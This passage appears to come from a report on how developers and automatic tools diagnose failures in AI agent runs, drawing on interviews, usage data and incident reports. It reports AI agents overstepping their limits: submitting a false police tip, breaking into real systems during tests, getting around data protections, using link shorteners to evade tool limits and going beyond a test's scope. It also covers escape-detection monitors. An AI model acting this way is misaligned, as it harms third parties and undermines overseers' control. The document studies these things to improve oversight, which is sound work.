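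A method can still be useful if it points to a step near the faulty one. In the Magentic-One runs, the most effective method came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. The methods were better at finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the agent that most often caused Magentic-One's failures, which could help a developer decide what to improve first.

On TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 54.6% of the errors in web research, but identified both the place and the type correctly for only 18.3%. A flag can therefore mark the right step but give the wrong type of error. For coding, the figures were 23.8% and 5.0%, and three of the eight models couldn't process the longest records. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the coding runs as much longer, with more tool calls per task.

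Li and colleagues got better results by changing how the model reads the record. Their system, CodeTracer, arranges the steps in a tree, with a short summary of each. A step that changes the code or the environment starts a new branch, while steps that only look at files stay at the same level. The model reads the tree first and then opens the steps that look suspicious, much as developers did with the layers of DiLLS.

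With GPT-5, CodeTracer reached an F1 score of 48.0%, compared with 18.8% for the model alone, and used about half as much text. The tree contributed about 18 points of the gain with each of the three models tested. Intermediate layers may therefore help software for the same reason they help people, by making it easier to choose what to read. The size of the gain is uncertain because CodeTracer leads a simpler version by at least 27 points in the main results, but by only 1.2 to 5.1 points in an appendix that divides the runs by length.

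The task was probably easier than everyday diagnosis because Li and colleagues chose runs with a clear chain of errors and enough evidence in the record. They also removed runs that timed out, so the results don't cover failures like the one in the Blender task.

The papers that introduced the three collections didn't test the newest models, and later methods and models would probably do better. Accuracy also depends heavily on the runs. In Zhu and Pu's small simulated system, the best model nearly always found the right step when it had the full record.

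### What a person gets from an automatic flag

With GPT-5, 45% of the steps that CodeTracer flagged were faulty, and it found 51% of all faulty steps. At those rates, in a run of 40 steps with four faulty ones, it would flag four or five steps, about two of them correctly, and miss the other two faulty steps.

A developer could save a lot of reading by checking five flagged steps instead of 40, and can recognize a false alarm. Someone who can't read the steps can't tell which flags are right, and the original mistake may be in an unflagged step.

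The Who&When tests instructed GPT-4o to pick an agent to blame even if none had made an obvious mistake. That is reasonable when every run has failed, but in daily use the same instructions would lead it to blame an agent for every successful run. It would also blame an agent when the cause lies outside the record, as with the lost reply in the meeting room example. Software that flags faults in everyday use needs the option to report that the record doesn't show a cause.

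Knowing where a fault is may not be enough to fix it. In one debug-gym task, a program that replaces lines in a file changed the last line when given line number 0, instead of rejecting the number. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B kept rewriting the code that reads the line numbers, which was the right place, but never identified the missing check for out-of-range numbers. A person whose display highlighted that code could get stuck in the same way. A flag is more useful if it comes with evidence, such as "Input: line 0. Line changed: last."

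### Why a repair does not show that a person would understand

If an agent can use runtime signals to fix its own mistakes, a person may not need to diagnose them. Li and colleagues tried this by giving agents CodeTracer's diagnosis of a failed run and letting them start again. Success rates rose for every model. But agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, and it's unclear whether the researchers compared these results with unaided second attempts or with the original failed runs.

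Such repairs don't show that a person would have found the cause from the same information. A model can read hundreds of variable values in a function record, but those values would mean little to someone who doesn't know Python. In the Blender case, a rule about the ground plane was enough for the agent, but the evaluator would first have had to discover that rule.

A repair doesn't show that the agent understood the cause. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a repair counted as successful if it passed the developers' tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with function records passed for 63.8% of the bugs, but its changes covered all the lines that the developers had changed for only 51.2%. So for at least one bug in eight, it passed the tests without changing all of those lines. Many of these fixes may be good, but others may remove the symptom that the tests check and leave the cause in place.

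Many everyday tasks lack reliable tests. If the agent in the meeting room example could see that it already held Birch, it could cancel Elm without the user's help. The user would get the right room but might never learn that a timeout can hide a successful booking, and the next lost reply could cause the same problem.

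## Interviews, use at work and incidents

People in experiments look at a display because the researchers have asked them to, but at work they decide for themselves whether to look, usually with other tasks waiting. Interviews, usage data and incident reports give some idea of what they do.

### What developers want to see

Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers, two product managers and two interface designers, all of whom had used coding agents for more than a year. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished. Others also followed the intermediate steps if a task was ambiguous or risky. The participants wanted to know how the agent had divided up the task and which tools it had used, but they doubted agents' summaries because these often described actions without evidence that the agent had carried them out. They preferred displays based on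 actions they could observe.

Agents told the participants about errors but rarely explained the causes. The logs listed separate symptoms, such as a failed command or a compilation error, without connecting them to the plan or to earlier steps, so the participants had to do more debugging to find the cause.

The eight developers interviewed for *DiLLS* did much of this work by hand. Three took notes and reorganized what they had read, and two of those rebuilt the agents' plans from the log. One often had to infer whether the agents had done what they planned, because the log didn't record it. Another, who had worked on a system for analyzing stocks, checked the order of the steps first, because the details of each step didn't matter if the order was wrong. The agents had to gather news, look up past prices, and then combine the two.

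After finding a failed step, developers still had to work out how much it mattered. One pointed out that a later action can make up for an earlier failure. Another had to sort failures by priority, which took a long time when there were many. If a display marks every failed action in the same red, readers have to do this sorting themselves.

Both teams were looking for problems a new tool could solve, and they asked about difficulties. Their interviews are a good source of ideas about what displays lack, but they can't show how often those gaps lead to a wrong diagnosis.

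### What developers do when time is short

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the run, by restricting what the agent could do, agreeing on a plan with it, and splitting the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, so the agent finished them quickly and the results were fairly easy to check.

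When developers did notice trouble during a run, it was often because the run had taken unusually long or the conversation had gone on for many turns. One had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for. Elapsed time is a crude runtime signal that doesn't identify the cause. Another developer had given up on correcting agents mid-run and instead stopped the run, changed the prompt and started again, which may remove a fault without revealing where it was.

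Most of the discussion was about review after the run, where the developers relied on shortcuts:

| What they checked | What they took it to show | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | What the agent did | The agent may have skipped steps or added others |
| Test results | That the code is correct | The tests may miss the fault |
| A quick look at changes, reasons and summaries | That nothing important is wrong | Small errors are easy to overlook |
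| Agreement between two agents | That the answer is well founded | Both agents may make the same mistake |

The first shortcut is a poor basis for diagnosis. One developer looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what the agent did in between. But in the real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their plans. These departures didn't predict whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code, so a display that flagged every one would raise many needless alarms. Showing the plan and the executed steps side by side would be more useful, because someone who already suspects a fault could see where they differ.

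Test results are better evidence, provided the person sees the test output and not just the agent's claim about it. One developer routinely told the agent to run the tests and show the results. Several participants acknowledged that this method is only as reliable as the tests.

Not every developer took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Careful review takes time, even for experts. One developer who wanted a change as small as a different font size spent quite a while understanding the agent's code. Others had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

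One participant, a developer, made an intermediate layer on demand for large code changes by asking the agent to trace all the function calls and draw a diagram of how data moved through them. The diagram showed whether the main components were in place and properly connected. However, it described the finished code rather than the run that produced it, and the agent could have drawn a connection that didn't exist.

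These developers relied on the kind of material that the VibeTrace participants distrusted. The two findings may be compatible, because people can distrust a summary and still use it when the alternative is to read the whole record. Attention may also fade. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's work.

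Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now take on longer tasks. Less experienced users who run agents for longer probably find oversight harder than these developers did.

### Approvals and interruptions

Usage data cover far more people than interviews can, though in less depth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

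Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the same data less reassuringly, under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

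Both descriptions fit the numbers. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Many of those turns needed no interruption, since the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The data don't show whether people were paying attention. In a July interview with Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled reading every permission request extremely carefully when Claude Code first came out, and frequently refusing. A log of approvals would not distinguish the requests she read and accepted from requests that somebody else accepted unread. An uninterrupted turn also looks the same whether or not the user was watching.

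In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which resembles the cue that Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about. A runtime signal that shows what the agent is waiting for could help users tell a slow test from an endless loop. However, Claude itself sorted the interruptions by reason, and for privacy reasons Anthropic couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand.

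People seem to be less involved in the runs that are hardest to diagnose. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The true figures could be higher, because customers may review the work in ways Anthropic can't see.

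Less supervision can be reasonable if agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Heavy users would in any case not have time for full review. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later study by Anthropic. Reading a median-length session from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection would take almost an hour at the pace of the specialists who labeled failed runs.

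### A dispute over "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, Anthropic shortened what Claude Code shows by default, replacing the names of the files the agent read with a line such as "Read 3 files". Some users objected on Hacker News, a technology forum.

One user had often noticed from the file names that the agent needed more context, and had interrupted it early, saving thousands of tokens. Another thought a bare count was no more useful than a spinning icon. A user with a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, had a more serious complaint. Sighted users could glance at extra detail and ignore it, but this user had to choose between a count that revealed almost nothing and a verbose mode that added a lot of other output.

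Boris Cherny of Anthropic (bcherny) replied that the company wanted defaults that suit most users and that everyone else can customize. Cherny agreed that users should be able to follow what the model is doing, and thought that better models might one day justify hiding more, but not yet. Anthropic then changed the verbose mode to show full file paths again and hide more of the other details.

Someone who knows the project can see from a file name that the agent is looking in the wrong place, without opening the file. The count shows only that the agent is still busy, which may be all that many users want to know. The forum comments show that a summary can remove detail that some people use to steer an agent. But they come from people who care enough to write them, so they can't show how many users had read the names or how often the names had helped.

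### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, an AI model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police first heard of the tip 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

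At least two records of the event existed. The police website had stored the tip, and Anthropic must have had some record of the run, because it could name the model, the date and the task. But the website's record was labeled as spam, and the tip never reached the police. The label spared investigators a false lead, but it also meant that nobody there had a reason to ask who had sent the tip. After Anthropic alerted the police, they found the entry within three days, and it was enough to confirm the event.

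The Associated Press report doesn't explain why Anthropic took so long to find the run or to report it. Part of the reason may be that when a website accepts a form, there is no error, retry or timeout to display. The model's job was to carry out tasks on web pages, so the submission may even have looked like a success. A signal for broken constraints would have flagged it only if there had been a rule against sending forms to the police.

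Anthropic published its own account on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes other cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that protected some data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Shortened links could also confuse someone reading the log, because if it records only the address the agent requested, it shows the shortening service and not the page behind it.

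Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It left out the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders will find it hard to judge which display would have revealed each problem.

### Searching millions of transcripts

In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

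The transcripts contained evidence of the incidents, but Anthropic had trouble finding all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found that one of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

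The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At half an hour per transcript, a person would have needed 4.6 million hours to review the flagged ones.

A public address in a run that should have had no internet access is an unusually informative signal, because it shows both that the run is suspicious and that the test environment must have been connected. The transcript wouldn't show the misunderstanding that led to the connection, since it wouldn't include what two companies had assumed about each other's work.

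The same signal would have been much less useful in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, so a connection was normal in every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. To pick out those nine, a display would have needed a list of the systems the model was allowed to access.

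Since these incidents, Anthropic has also introduced software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the software blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person learns of the event when it happens, instead of months later from a search. The software probably wouldn't have stopped the false police tip, though, because that model was supposed to be using the web.

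Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for the logs of the incidents disclosed in July and complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't released them. Without the logs, outsiders have to rely on the company's summary of what its own models did.

### Asking reviewers to reconstruct a run

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell, and incident reports cover only the failures that somebody found. Neither can show how often reviewers looked at a display and misunderstood the run. Reviewers may also have too much to look at. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that include oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene.

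An organization could measure how well its reviewers understand runs by having them reconstruct finished ones. Each reviewer would see the usual display and write down what the agent did, in what order, and what went wrong. Somebody would then compare the answer with the full log. In the meeting room example, a reviewer who saw only the agent's closing message would probably leave out the first request for Birch.

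Each reviewer's answers would show what they missed, and comparing reviewers would help show whether the mistakes came from the display or the reviewing. If nobody can reconstruct a step from the display but most people can from the log, the display is missing something. If half the reviewers can reconstruct it from the same display, the others may need training or more time. The score should count the cause separately from the other steps, because a reviewer could get nine out of ten steps right and still miss the cause.

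Some of the test runs should contain no fault, so reviewers can't assume there is one to find. The test would also be more realistic if the test runs arrived unannounced among ordinary ones, since people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.
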